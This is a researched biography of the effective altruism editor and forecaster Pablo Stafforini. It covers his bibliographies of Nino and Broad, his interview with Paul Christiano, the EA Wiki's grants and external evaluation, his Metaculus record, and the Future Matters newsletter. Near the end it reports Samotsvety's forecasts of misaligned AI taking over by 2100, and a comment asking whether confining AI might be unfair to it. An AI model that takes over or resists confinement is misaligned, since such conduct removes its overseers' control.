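# Pablo Stafforini: a professional biography

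## Philosophy in Buenos Aires and early work in effective altruism

Pablo Stafforini is an Argentine researcher and editor, trained in philosophy, who has worked in the effective altruism movement since its early years. He now automates workflows at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence. Before that he directed Tlön, a small translation nonprofit, and led the effective altruism movement's online encyclopedia.

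Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare charities, careers and fields of research by how much an extra pound or hour achieves, and many give a fixed share of their income to charity. Some also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists give great weight to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Much of the movement's debate takes place on the EA Forum, its main online discussion site, which also contains a good part of the evidence about Stafforini's career.

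### Training and the philosophers' bibliographies

Little about his education is documented. In a 2020 interview about his forecasting methods, he told Jungwon that he had got to know the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill more than ten years earlier, while studying at Oxford, which would place him there in 2010 or earlier. Later in the interview, he explained his lack of a computing background by saying "I'm just a philosopher". These remarks suggest that he studied philosophy at Oxford, but he didn't say so explicitly, or mention a degree, college or thesis.

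In his forum profile, Stafforini calls Buenos Aires his native city and mentions living nomadically for many years, but he names no university. It is therefore unclear whether he studied philosophy in Buenos Aires before going to England.

The philosophical material Stafforini has made public is mostly bibliography. One page of his website is about Carlos Santiago Nino, a philosopher and jurist. According to Herder's *Carlos Nino*, Nino (1943–1993) came from Buenos Aires and won Argentina's Platinum Konex Prize for his work in ethics. He wrote on criminal responsibility, the theory of action, the moral basis of human rights and the design of constitutions. In *Presentación*, their introduction to a collection on his thought, Alegre and Montero place him among the first members of SADAF, an Argentine society for analytic philosophy. They write that SADAF was one of the refuges where people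 could go on thinking about human rights and democracy under the military government.

Stafforini's *Carlos Santiago Nino* opens with tributes to Nino and then lists available works by and about him. The list includes thirteen articles by Nino, eleven of them from the legal philosophy journal *Doxa*; a debate with the jurist Eugenio Zaffaroni that ran across three issues of the magazine *No hay derecho*; eleven pieces about Nino; and three reviews of his books. Malem Seña (1995) had already published a printed guide, also titled *Carlos Santiago Nino*, as a "bio-bibliographical sketch" in a Miami law review two years after Nino's death. No dated item on Stafforini's page is later than 2003, which hints that he compiled it in the 2000s, possibly before effective altruism existed as a movement, but he could also have compiled a list of older works later.

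The bibliography shows a sustained interest in moral and legal philosophy, and a taste for collecting and ordering other people's writing. It includes a 1987 article on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. That subject is close to the concerns of effective altruists, but a bibliographer lists everything, so the entry is no sign that this article drew Stafforini to Nino.

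The same taste led Stafforini to compile a second bibliography, for the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who died in 1971. *C. D. Broad* builds on two existing bibliographies, one of which stopped at July 1959, and adds his own research online and "at various British libraries". Of the public evidence of his training, this bibliography comes closest to scholarly work.

### How early was he?

Stafforini writes on *About*, the biographical page of his website, that he has been part of the effective altruism community "since its inception". An earlier version of the text, from when he was directing Tlön, makes the same claim. How accurate the claim is depends partly on what counts as the community's beginning.

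The earliest plausible date is 2009, when Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. The University of Oxford's *1000 people match Oxford philosopher's '10% of future income' charity pledge* (2015) puts its membership after twelve months at 64. MacAskill first met Ord in May 2009, in the gardens of an Oxford college, as he recalls in *getting inspired by cost effective giving*. A student who got to know both men in Oxford by 2010 would have been there very close to the start, when the organised movement was still very small. This supports taking "since its inception" at face value, but it rests on Stafforini's recollection ten years later.

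The earliest dated evidence is *Paul christiano on cause prioritization* (Stafforini, 2014), an interview that Stafforini's own online catalogue dates to 23 March 2014. Paul Christiano was then a graduate student in computer science at Berkeley and a research adviser to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The forum's copy is listed under an administrator's account and identifies the interviewer only as Pablo, which is consistent with the catalogue. Stafforini's questions suggest that he already knew the movement well. He refers to arguments that Christiano had made "in public talks and private conversation", and he knows which of the movement's donors have giving records going back a decade.

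### The interview with Christiano

Cause prioritization, the subject of the interview, is research into which broad areas of work do the most good, rather than which charity is best within one area. Christiano was mainly interested in two kinds. The first is comparing causes directly, using what people already know about them. He pointed to GiveWell Labs, an American project for finding good uses of philanthropic money, as an example. The second is working out how changes made today, such as less poverty or faster technological progress, affect the very long run. Good work of the second kind was rare, and Christiano leaned towards thinking that few people had tried it, since he saw hardly any public record of failed attempts.

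Stafforini then asked why donors should fund such research rather than the best charities already known. Christiano based his answer on how much there was left to learn. He would not have been surprised if his best guess at a charity in ten years were several times better than his current one. A donor who believes that does better to wait than to give now, and may do better still by paying to speed up the learning. Christiano made an exception for giving that teaches the donor and others something. He had little interest in scaling up global health programmes that already worked.

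Stafforini noted that all the effective altruists he could think of with long donation records had once supported causes they would now rate as significantly worse than their current ones. He took this as support for the premise that research can uncover much better options. The inference is weaker than it looks, because people who change their minds nearly always rank the new view above the old one, whether or not they have learned anything. A change of values would also produce the same pattern as a discovery about the facts.

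He also pressed on the cost of waiting, and this drew the longest answer in the interview. Christiano considered three reasons for giving sooner.

- *Good done now compounds.* A cash transfer to a poor family earns a very high return at first. But the benefit spreads to more and more people, and as it spreads its growth falls towards that of the world economy, which is lower than the interest a saver earns. The early burst works as a one-off multiplier on the gift. It makes the gift valuable without making it urgent, because the same multiplier will be there next year unless something is eroding it.
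- *Today's problems will go away.* Christiano saw no evidence for this. The problems of the present seemed to him to matter more for the long run than those of two centuries ago, and he expected new technology to keep adding to them.
- *Well-informed donors are multiplying, so the best opportunities will run out.* He found this fairly compelling, and then cut it down with arithmetic. If such donors account for 0.1 per cent of philanthropy and their share grows by 20 per cent a year, they reach 100 per cent in about forty years, since 1.2 multiplied by itself 38 times is roughly 1,000. Growth at that pace can only be a brief episode, and people inside a small, fast-growing group are badly placed to notice this.

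One possible exception was money spent on recruiting more effective altruists. Christiano had heard that some people around the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which later ran the EA Forum, estimated the return on outreach at more than 30 per cent a year. He called this view an "epistemic error" but left the reasons for another occasion. When a reader asked for them in the comments, someone other than Christiano offered a guess.

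Stafforini next raised an objection from Brian Tomasik, an essayist in the movement, who had argued that charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10 to 100 at most, and by much less within a field. If so, donors gain less from choosing well. Christiano partly agreed. He said that improvements to society tend to help with many problems at once, which narrows the gaps between causes, and that a small group of careful donors may just displace money from other careful donors. Neither point troubled him much, because large differences could remain despite both, and published research informs other careful donors as well as the people who paid for it.

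When Stafforini asked for practical advice, the answer was to support the organisations doing this research or to do the research oneself. Someone who wants to scale up a proven programme can usually earn money and donate it. Research on priorities needs people more than money, so ability and enthusiasm for a particular project matter more. Christiano and Grace (2014), in *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research*, discussed the same subject by email three days after the date of Stafforini's interview, so others in the movement were asking his question that same week.

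### Buenos Aires and the forum

By August 2014 he was promoting these ideas in Argentina. On LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence where he posts as Pablo, he announced the fifth Buenos Aires meetup of the site's readers for 9 August. He planned to give a short introductory talk on effective altruism, followed by a discussion. The four earlier meetups suggest a small group that had lasted for some time, but the announcement doesn't give their dates or attendance.

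The oldest posts on Stafforini's current forum account date from that September. One collects quotations about effective altruism, and another, posted the next day, shares an article from *The Economist*. In November he posted a list of effective altruism blogs.

In a comment from the period, Stafforini disputed Bernadette Young's estimate that having a child costs an effective altruist £2,000 per parent per year, spread over a working life. He objected that the figure left out the time value of money. He took £175,000 as the cost of a child to a couple, treated it as a lump sum due at the outset, and spread each parent's half over fifty years at 5 per cent interest. This gave about £4,700 a year (the standard formula gives nearer £4,800). Adding Tomasik's estimate of the time that parents give up raised the total to about £11,000.

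Ord replied that parents pay over about twenty years, which reduces the £4,700 to £3,000, and that a more realistic interest rate of 3 per cent reduces it to £2,500. Stafforini accepted the £3,000 if the costs were in fact spread that way. Young criticized the larger sum because Tomasik had counted playing with a toddler as work, and Tomasik then cut his estimate of the lost time from about $380,000 to about $100,000. The original £2,000 therefore held up fairly well. Stafforini told Young that someone who thinks a number is inflated should replace it with a better one, not leave the item out.

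In another comment, Stafforini responded to a user who had written that animals and plants have as much right to exist as humans do. He doubted that rights for insentient things were compatible with effective altruism, since helping others presupposes "someone for whom things can go well or badly", a condition that sentient animals meet but plants do not.

These documents show Stafforini as a well-connected participant from March 2014 onwards. From 2009 until then, the only source is his own account, which the documents don't contradict.

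### *Doing Good Better*

MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) introduced effective altruism to general readers. Stafforini writes that, as MacAskill's research assistant, he was "responsible for much of the background research" for the book. In 2020 he told Jungwon, more modestly, that he had "helped Will with his book" and had worked at CEA "for a number of years". He gave no dates for either job.

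In *All of Pablo_Stafforini2's Comments + Replies*, Stafforini told another forum user that MacAskill was working on a book and thinking hard about how to make the movement's ideas appeal to a wider audience without losing precision. One way was to make them more personal, so the book would include interviews with prominent effective altruists and leading researchers. The comment is undated but must predate the book's publication, and Stafforini clearly knew the plan of the book. This makes the research job more credible than a line in a later biography could on its own.

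It is unclear how large the job was. All of these statements are Stafforini's, "much of" is his estimate of his share, and he doesn't identify any specific chapter, calculation or interview as his work.

Stafforini is also one of eight people thanked for "helpful comments and suggestions" in a manuscript on moral philosophy written for a Cambridge University Press series. This is the usual wording for people who read a draft, and it doesn't imply that he was paid or helped with the research.

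## Building the effective altruism wiki

In April 2020, Stafforini received $17,000 to spend six months writing the first articles of an encyclopedia of effective altruism. It launched on the EA Forum as the EA Wiki in early 2021, and by then he was working on it full-time.

### Earlier attempts and the first grant

Others had tried this before. CEA had built EA Concepts, a small set of well-written articles on the movement's main ideas, then gave it a lower priority and never went back to it. Aaron Gertler, who ran the wiki project at CEA, explained in *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* (2021) that this was because writing and maintaining anything close to a complete list of the movement's concepts takes a great deal of time. Other attempts had found few readers or lost their editors within months. Stafforini looked into the wikis of other communities and concluded that the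 usual cause of failure was a lack of contributors.

Jonas Vollmer, who argued for the first grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report, says Stafforini was the project manager of EA Concepts and one of its main authors. Vollmer also lists Stafforini's research job on *Doing Good Better*, though he may have taken this from the application.

The fund's managers were sceptical at first, because the application didn't cover how the project would run or who would maintain it later. Vollmer sent follow-up questions and suggested that Stafforini approach CEA, so that the new articles could update or replace EA Concepts. The answers partly reassured Vollmer. He estimated a 35 per cent chance that someone would maintain the encyclopedia well in the longer term, which he thought was high enough for a cheap grant.

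The Long-Term Future Fund paid the $17,000. It lists the grant among its own payments, and the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) describes its own first grant to the wiki as a renewal of that one. However, Gertler credits the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement, and one passage in a later evaluation attributes the money to CEA.

### Articles that double as tags

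The wiki's main design idea came from LessWrong. Forum users already tagged posts so that readers could find everything on a subject. In the new system, most tags also became encyclopedia articles. A reader who clicked on "longtermism" under a post would see an explanation of the term, followed by a list of posts with that tag. The list would grow as users tagged new posts, without anyone editing the article.

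There were exceptions. "EA London Update" made sense as a tag but not as an article. Gertler's team marked the article on the economist Abhijit Banerjee "wiki only" because the subject was too narrow for a tag.

Stafforini began by creating about 150 one-sentence stubs so that other editors would have something to work from, and then started to expand them. He and Gertler also moved much of EA Concepts into the wiki, leaving out material that no longer fitted, such as articles on charity recommendations from 2017.

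Gertler expected the forum to supply what earlier wikis had lacked. Hundreds of people visited it every day, its domain ranked well in search engines, and CEA had developers who could fix and extend the software. Search engines did help in at least one case. In May 2021, a forum user noticed that Google was showing the wiki's article on iterated embryo selection as its featured answer for that term.

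### Should it have been on Wikipedia?

An anonymous commenter on Gertler's plan asked why the movement needed its own wiki. The commenter argued that Wikipedia had far more readers and volunteers, existed in many languages, and would force effective altruists to engage with opposing views. Wikipedia also has a notability rule, which roughly requires a subject to have substantial coverage in independent sources before it can have an article. The commenter considered this rule about 90 per cent an advantage, because most of the value would come from subjects that met it, and articles on subjects that didn't would be the most likely to go out of date.

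Stafforini had edited Wikipedia for 17 years, though actively only at certain periods. He replied that he thought the rule too strict even for Wikipedia, and worse for a specialist work, whose readers want precisely the subjects that a general encyclopedia leaves out. "Patient philanthropy", the idea of investing money now in order to give more later, would fail the test, for example. Wikipedia's WikiProject Effective Altruism, a group of editors who work on the subject, also warns in its to-do list that many EA Wiki topics would not qualify.

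Before starting the wiki, Stafforini spent a few months adding such material directly to Wikipedia and "felt pretty disappointed with the outcome". He didn't say what had gone wrong, so this is little more than one experienced editor's testimony, but the critic found it telling and conceded that the notability problem was bigger than expected.

Gertler added that Vipul Naik had once paid people to write Wikipedia articles on effective altruism topics, until Wikipedia banned the most productive of these writers and its administrators froze the project. CEA could pay for articles on its own site without being subject to Wikipedia's rules on paid editing.

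Stafforini still called full-time editing of Wikipedia's effective altruism content one of the most impactful things that a competent and dedicated member of the movement could do. He objected only to making Wikipedia the home of a comprehensive encyclopedia of effective altruism. He and Darius Meissner were also writing a guide for would-be Wikipedia editors. The result may be "Wikipedia editing is important, tractable, and neglected", a post that appeared on the forum that November under another user's name.

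The critic's other objection, about upkeep, was harder to answer. Gertler had guessed that a wiki run only by volunteers would need 15 to 20 hours of work a month. The critic, who had seen a former employer struggle to keep an internal wiki current, was sure this was far too low, and said that CEA had a history of underestimating the upkeep its projects needed.

Gertler answered that 15 to 20 hours a month was the bare minimum, enough for someone to look at many of the articles about once a year and correct bad edits. For the wiki to flourish, he suggested spending three hours a year on each of 500 articles, or 125 hours a month. He also made the fair point that an article on wild animal suffering doesn't suddenly become wrong the way a page of office passwords does. His higher figure was more than six times the minimum, and he had no plan yet for finding those hours.

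Stafforini accepted that similar wikis had a poor record. He said he had treated the first grant as an experiment and that it had gone well, since he had written more than he had promised and enjoyed it more than he had expected. He estimated a 65 per cent chance that he would stay for at least five more years or find a suitable replacement. The critic wasn't much worried about Stafforini leaving, since CEA could hire another writer, but doubted whether CEA would keep paying for one.

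### The editing festival

To recruit volunteers, Gertler announced a month of tagging and editing, from 7 April to 7 May, in *The EA Forum Editing Festival has begun!* (2021). He offered at least a dozen prizes from a pool of at least $5,000, all as donations to charities of the winners' choice. Users applied about 30 tags the day before the announcement and about 300 the day after.

The editing festival's results were good for tags but poor for articles. According to *The EA Forum Editing Festival is over!*, users tagged every post above a modest score, and one of them, Maria Shakhova, applied more than 800 tags despite having written only one comment on the forum. The organisers gave a total of $5,050 to thirteen people. But the daily rate of tagging soon fell back to its starting level, and nearly all the edits to articles came from Stafforini, his assistant Leonardo and a volunteer, Michael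 Aird.

Views of the tag and wiki pages rose from about 4,400 between 1 January and 24 February to about 16,700 between 1 April and 24 May. Part of the increase came from a test in which CEA sent visitors from some EA Concepts pages to the matching wiki articles. The organisers considered this a small fraction of the change, but EA Concepts lost about 4,000 views while the wiki gained about 12,000, so the test could account for as much as a third of the increase.

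### The second grant

The EA Infrastructure Fund renewed the funding that spring with $34,200 for six months. About 55 per cent of this was Stafforini's salary, and he could spend the rest on assistants and contractors.

Max Daniel, who wrote up the grant, hoped that the wiki would help newcomers get oriented and establish shared terminology. He also thought it would give people with spare time something useful to do. He praised Stafforini's writing and his knowledge of the movement, and credited him with writing 80,000 words in six months, though only 65,000 words of his were on the wiki as late as September 2021. The difference may be because Stafforini drafted in his own notes before moving text to the wiki.

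Daniel was less sure of him as a strategist and project manager. He thought there might have been a case for writing less and showing readers early articles sooner, and he would have liked an analysis of why similar projects had failed. He wrote that at the next renewal he would look for a more developed strategy and data on how people used the wiki.

### Sempere's evaluation

Those data came in December 2021 from *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki*, which Sempere wrote for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small organisation that works on forecasting and evaluation. Stafforini and Daniel commissioned the study and read it before publication, and the EA Infrastructure Fund paid for it. The grantee and the grantmaker were thus the evaluator's clients, which is a reason for some caution, but this doesn't seem to have made him gentle. Sempere began with a sceptical to negative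 view of the wiki, having found the tags useful but hardly used the rest, and he published several conclusions that neither client can have hoped for.

By Stafforini's count, the wiki had about 115,000 words in September 2021. He had written 65,000, volunteers had added 18,000, and 32,000 came from EA Concepts. Sempere divided the $51,200 from the first two grants by Stafforini's 65,000 words and got $0.79 a word. Counting the 200,000 or more words in Stafforini's notes would lower this to about $0.25. Experienced freelance writers charged around $0.30 a word and the best-paid $1.50, so Sempere judged the work inexpensive. Stafforini himself received less than $0.79 a word because some of the money paid for an assistant.

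He also divided the cost by the 68,627 page views in the twelve months from 1 October 2020, which gave $0.75 a view. In his summary, he presents this as a good result, although Robert Miles's videos about AI safety, one of his own comparisons, cost about $0.10 a view. Viewing a video is so different from viewing a reference article that little can be concluded from either figure.

Among festival participants, Stafforini had made 2,142 wiki edits, Aird 734, and the next most active editor 49. Stafforini had made about two-thirds of the total and Aird nearly a quarter, while more than a hundred participants had made no edits to articles. Daniel's hope that the wiki would give many people a satisfying way to contribute had not come true. Sempere doubted that much was lost, since newcomers could get similar benefits from writing posts and comments.

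Sempere's main complaint, though, was about time. Stafforini reported usually working 35 hours a week, and 20 in the months before the evaluation, which gives 1,040 to 1,800 hours a year. Ben West of CEA had reported 1,800 hours of reading time over twelve months. For the same period, CEA's analytics showed 68,627 views averaging 77 seconds, which Sempere converted into 1,016 hours. He called the two reading figures roughly the same, but the first is 77 per cent larger than the second. The conversion also looks like a mistake, because 68,627 views of 77 seconds come to about 1,468 hours.

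The table shows how many hours people spent on the wiki's pages for each hour that Stafforini worked, under each of these figures.

| Reading time in the year | If he worked 1,040 hours | If he worked 1,800 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,016 hours (Sempere's conversion) | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 1,468 hours (corrected) | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| 1,800 hours (West) | 1.73 | 1.00 |

Stafforini worked the shorter week for only part of the year, so the right-hand column is probably more accurate. With the error corrected, readers spent a little less time on the wiki than he did, which is still close to Sempere's rough ratio of one to one. Sempere thought this was a bad trade because Stafforini was an experienced member of the movement and most readers were probably more junior.

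However, the ratio is a weak measure of value. Sempere points out that people spend very little time on Google but save a lot of time by using it. Someone who finds the right paper through a wiki article in thirty seconds adds almost nothing to the total reading time, which also excludes the hour they spend on the paper. But the analytics also counted people who only wanted a list of posts as wiki readers, because the data included every page whose address began with "/tag".

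The comparison also sets one year's work against one year's reading, although people can keep reading an article for years. Views hardly changed when Stafforini cut back his work while waiting for the next grant, which suggests that the existing articles and tags drew readers without constant attention. It also weakens the case for paying someone to keep adding more.

Sempere acknowledged the larger gap, that he had measures of effort and attention but not of the good that resulted. Aird told him the wiki was very useful and said he often sent articles to newcomers, but the local groups Sempere belonged to barely used it. A survey of researchers might have helped. Stafforini had already sent out some surveys, but Sempere didn't analyse the answers in depth.

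Stafforini posted questions about the wiki's future on Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events and earn scores for accuracy. Ten forecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that the wiki would continue to exist. Sixteen expected it to receive between 3 and 30 per cent of the forum's traffic, a range too wide to be informative. Six thought it unlikely that volunteers would write most of it.

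Sempere concluded that the wiki was probably worth funding but that Stafforini could be doing something more ambitious. He thought the wiki's output so far did not justify its cost, and he supported funding it mainly because the forum was growing and the articles might become more useful with it. As alternatives for Stafforini, he mentioned original research or a job at one of the movement's research organisations. Failing that, Stafforini could build on the wiki, for instance with longer articles or a book. Sempere acknowledged that Stafforini was unusually well suited to wikis and might judge this one's prospects better than an outsider could.

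Better software seemed unlikely to attract readers and editors. CEA had added a way to vote on edits, which Stafforini had expected to increase engagement, but he told Sempere that he didn't think it had made a difference.

### The third grant and after

Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), in *September-December 2021*, list a five-month grant of $31,300 from the fund to Stafforini, with 80 per cent of his time for the wiki and 20 per cent for exploring other projects. They cite Sempere's evaluation as one basis for the grant and say that they wanted to help Stafforini identify work that might have more impact. This brought his three grants to a total of $82,500. The fund also paid $1,700 for the evaluation, to cover 30 of the 50 to 80 hours that Sempere spent on it.

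It is unclear when Stafforini stopped leading the wiki. Five months from the start of 2022 would have ended around the middle of that year. He was still editing on 16 April, when he last changed the EA Forum Wiki's article *Wikis*, and by then he had also started a newsletter. No title in his list of forum posts mentions a departure, and he doesn't seem to have given a reason in public. Given the terms of the last grant, a planned move to other work is plausible but unproven.

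Stafforini may have kept editing for some time. A later version of his forum profile, from his years at Tlön, lists 4,133 contributions to topics, the forum's newer name for wiki articles. If the forum counts these the same way as the 2,142 edits in the evaluation, he made nearly half of them after 2021.

No individual is on record as his successor. An apparently older version of the *Effective Altruism Wiki FAQ* left final decisions to the forum team and expressed hope of trying other forms of governance. According to the wiki's FAQ as of October 2026, anyone with a forum account could still edit articles and propose topics, and the forum's facilitation team decided which new topics to keep.

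The team's rules now suit a tagging system better than an encyclopedia. A new topic must be central to at least three existing posts by different authors, but it needs only a couple of sentences of explanation. The team rejects most topics about individuals, so it would probably reject a new article like the one on Banerjee. Contributors may still write full articles. In November 2026, the wiki's front page sorted the topics by subject and highlighted a few "core" ones, such as factory farming, around which forum users gather.

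Unlike many of its predecessors, the wiki has therefore outlasted its paid editor. It is harder to tell whether anyone maintains it well, as Vollmer hoped. The public data on readers and edits stop in 2021, so they don't show how much people used the wiki in 2025 or 2026, or how many articles have gone out of date.

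## Forecasting, the Future Matters newsletter and comments on AI

In spring 2021, while defending the plan for the wiki, Stafforini mentioned that forecasting was one of his hobbies. He forecast a 65 per cent chance that, over the next five years, he would stay on the project full-time or find a suitable replacement. That period ended in spring 2026, so the forecast can now be scored.

### Scoring the wiki forecast

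The Brier score is a common measure of the accuracy of forecasts about yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that the score for a set of forecasts is the mean of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

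Stafforini's forecast scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 if it came true and (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225 if it didn't. The evidence suggests it didn't, since his last known grant for the wiki would have run out in 2022 and no successor is on record. *Team achievements*, a page about the members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group he belongs to, describes him in May 2023 as editor of the Global Priorities Encyclopedia. The forum team looks after the wiki, but in the original exchange Stafforini was talking about a person employed full-time to write its articles.

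He therefore did worse than if he had said 50 per cent. That is weak evidence about his skill, because a good forecaster's 65 per cent predictions should fail about a third of the time. Someone whose 65 per cent predictions came true 65 per cent of the time would average 0.2275, only slightly better than the 0.25 for saying 50 per cent. The expected advantage would reach twice its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in an average, after about 160 independent forecasts of this kind. The wiki forecast was also partly about Stafforini's own plans, and he could have made it come true by staying.

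### Metaculus and the Bentham Prize

Metaculus offers a better test, since he answered many questions there that other people also answered. Users give a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a range for a number or a date. Metaculus has historically used log scores, which are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, the log score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

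The two rules differ most at extreme probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event a 5 per cent chance, another gives it 1 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.90 and 0.98, but their log scores are −3.0 and −4.6. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants good forecasts of rare, important events. It also averages scores over time, which rewards people for updating their predictions.

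Stafforini was using the site by December 2019. On 21 January 2020, he told EA Forum readers about a new Metaculus competition in *Announcing the Bentham Prize*. Every two weeks, the three users who made the most valuable contributions would receive Amazon gift cards worth $300, $200 and $100. The prize rewarded contributions that helped other forecasters, such as a well-explained prediction, a statistical model, a dataset or a correction to a badly worded question.

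According to Metaculus' *The Bentham prize*, Metaculus awarded the money. The rules mention unnamed "sponsors", so it is unclear whether anyone else contributed. Stafforini judged the first round with Daniel Filan and Tamay Besiroglu, and the judges couldn't enter. One of his own comments appears in the rules as an example of a useful comment. In it, he asked how a question about falling obesity rates would resolve if the definition of obesity changed and the old and new definitions gave different answers.

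The first round covered only questions on animal welfare. A Metaculus moderator wrote in *The Bentham Prize at Metaculus* that the round had started slowly, partly because "another matter" had distracted the site's users. This was probably the new coronavirus. In February, Metaculus launched a second prize that combined awards for comments with a forecasting tournament on the outbreak, as described in *Announcing Li Wenliang Prize*.

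Stafforini entered that tournament and several others. Metaculus' *Li Wenliang Forecasting Tournament I* and *Li Wenliang Tournament 2* were about COVID-19. In its *Road to recovery*, entrants forecast how much Americans would travel, to help with transit planning, and its *Foresight 2020 contest* covered possible signs of progress in society. The leaderboards show only the name "Pablo", but three of the placings match those Samotsvety lists under his full name.

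| Tournament | Dates | Questions he answered | Place | His points | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight 2020 | Oct 2019 – Oct 2020 | 13 | 5th | 673 | 817 |
| Li Wenliang I | Feb – June 2020 | 51 | 3rd | 2,611 | 2,680 |
| Li Wenliang 2 | March 2020 – Jan 2021 | 42 | 1st | 2,811 | 2,739 |
| Road to recovery | Oct 2020 – Feb 2021 | 16 | 1st | 1,488 | 1,481 |

The top-three places carried prizes of $200, $350 and $600. He also came tenth in Metaculus's four-question *Lockdown Tournament*. His Samotsvety entry omits the fifth and tenth places.

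These results are much better evidence of skill than the wiki forecast, but they have limits. The points came from a system that Metaculus replaced in November 2023. They added up across questions, which favoured people who answered every question. In the second Li Wenliang tournament, a user called Cory answered only 25 questions but averaged 72 points on each, compared with Stafforini's 67. Everyone in the top ten of Road to recovery answered all 16 questions, so volume doesn't explain Stafforini's win there, but he won by only seven points. Many of the questions also depended on the course of one pandemic, so someone who judged that well would have done well on dozens of them.

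Still, luck alone probably doesn't explain two wins and a third place in large fields. Stafforini has no published Brier score. Samotsvety gives scores from Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, for twelve of its sixteen listed members, but not for him. He says he is no longer active on Metaculus.

### Samotsvety's AI forecasts

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters that publishes joint probability estimates. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it as a team on a forecasting site now called INFER, where they won the team competition by wide margins in 2020 and 2021. Much of the group's reputation comes from those wins, but Stafforini did not contribute to them.

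It is unclear when he joined. He isn't among the forecasters thanked by name in Samotsvety's March 2022 forecast of nuclear risk, but he does appear in September 2022, nine months after Sempere's evaluation of the wiki. If he was already a member during the evaluation, that would be one more tie between him and Sempere, who was judging his work.

The September publication, Samotsvety (2022), is about the risks and arrival of advanced AI. Lifland surveyed eleven forecasters, including himself and Stafforini. For each question, he dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If two people say 10 and 50 per cent, their odds are 1/9 and 1, and the geometric mean is 1/3, which gives a combined probability of 25 per cent, compared with 30 per cent from a simple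 average.

Because some members had come from the effective altruism movement, Lifland also calculated separate figures for the five who had not been highly engaged in it before joining the group.

| Question | All eleven | The five | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
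| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The first two questions are conditional on no catastrophe intervening first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means roughly AI that changes the economy as profoundly as a cheap, complete substitute for human labour would.

Stafforini's own answers are not public, and they cannot be inferred from the group's figures, because members' estimates of the chance of a takeover ranged from 3 to 91.5 per cent.

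His part in the next forecast is less certain. In January 2023, Epoch, his future employer, asked the group to update its forecast of when AGI would arrive. Samotsvety (2023) used a stricter definition: the AI had to pass for human when judges trying to unmask it questioned it alongside a person who was more knowledgeable than 95 per cent of the population and could consult experts. On average, the forecasters gave a 31 per cent chance of this by 2030, 63 per cent by 2050 and 81 per cent by 2100. Stafforini is among the ten people thanked in the publication for joining the discussion "and/or submitting forecasts", but its table has only eight sets of numbers, so he may have joined the discussion without submitting a forecast.

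People disagree about how much these estimates are worth. Samotsvety warns that its track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year, and that members who think AI is important may have been more likely to take part. Lifland trusted the 2022 figures more than he would trust those of a typical group of superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), though he admitted to bias. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared the figures with those from a larger tournament, in which superforecasters had given much lower risks. The commenter cited the tournament's sample size and rewards for accuracy in its favour, but guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology.

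### *Future Matters*

During the same period, Stafforini and Matthew van der Merwe wrote *Future Matters*, a newsletter on longtermism and existential risk. It began with issue #0 on 22 March 2022, and eight more issues followed over the next year. Issue *#7*, from February 2023, describes it as a monthly selection and summary of research and news. The EA Forum version also included a conversation with a prominent researcher, and the newsletter had a podcast and a Spanish edition.

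The forum's list of posts by Stafforini, whose username there is Pablo, gives a rough idea of how the newsletter was received. The first issue got 20 comments and 109 points from readers' votes. Later issues got 31 to 81 points and at most five comments each. His post sharing the physicist Michael Nielsen's notes on effective altruism got about 220 points. Votes don't measure readership, and they leave out people who subscribed by email or listened to the podcast. The issues were also long, taking 12 to 24 minutes each to read.

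Issue 0 covered the governance of space, "future-proof" ethics and the launch of the Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Issue 6, published on 30 December 2022, three and a half months after the previous issue, covered FTX's collapse and arguments against the view that AI is an existential risk. Issue 7 discussed forecasts of when AGI would arrive, starting with Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power AGI would need.

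AI featured in the titles of seven of the nine issues. The last, on 21 March 2023, covered Microsoft's Bing Chat and what AI companies were saying about safety, and announced that the newsletter was pausing. It seems never to have resumed, since Stafforini now says on his website that he "used to write" one.

### Comments on Yudkowsky and Anthropic

Stafforini has shared and summarised a lot of writing about AI risk, but this doesn't show how much of it he agrees with. He has stated few views in his own name, mostly in short forum comments. In one of these comments, he only asked for more detail about a post's suggestion that some ways of controlling AI, such as confining it to a closed system, might be unfair to the AI.

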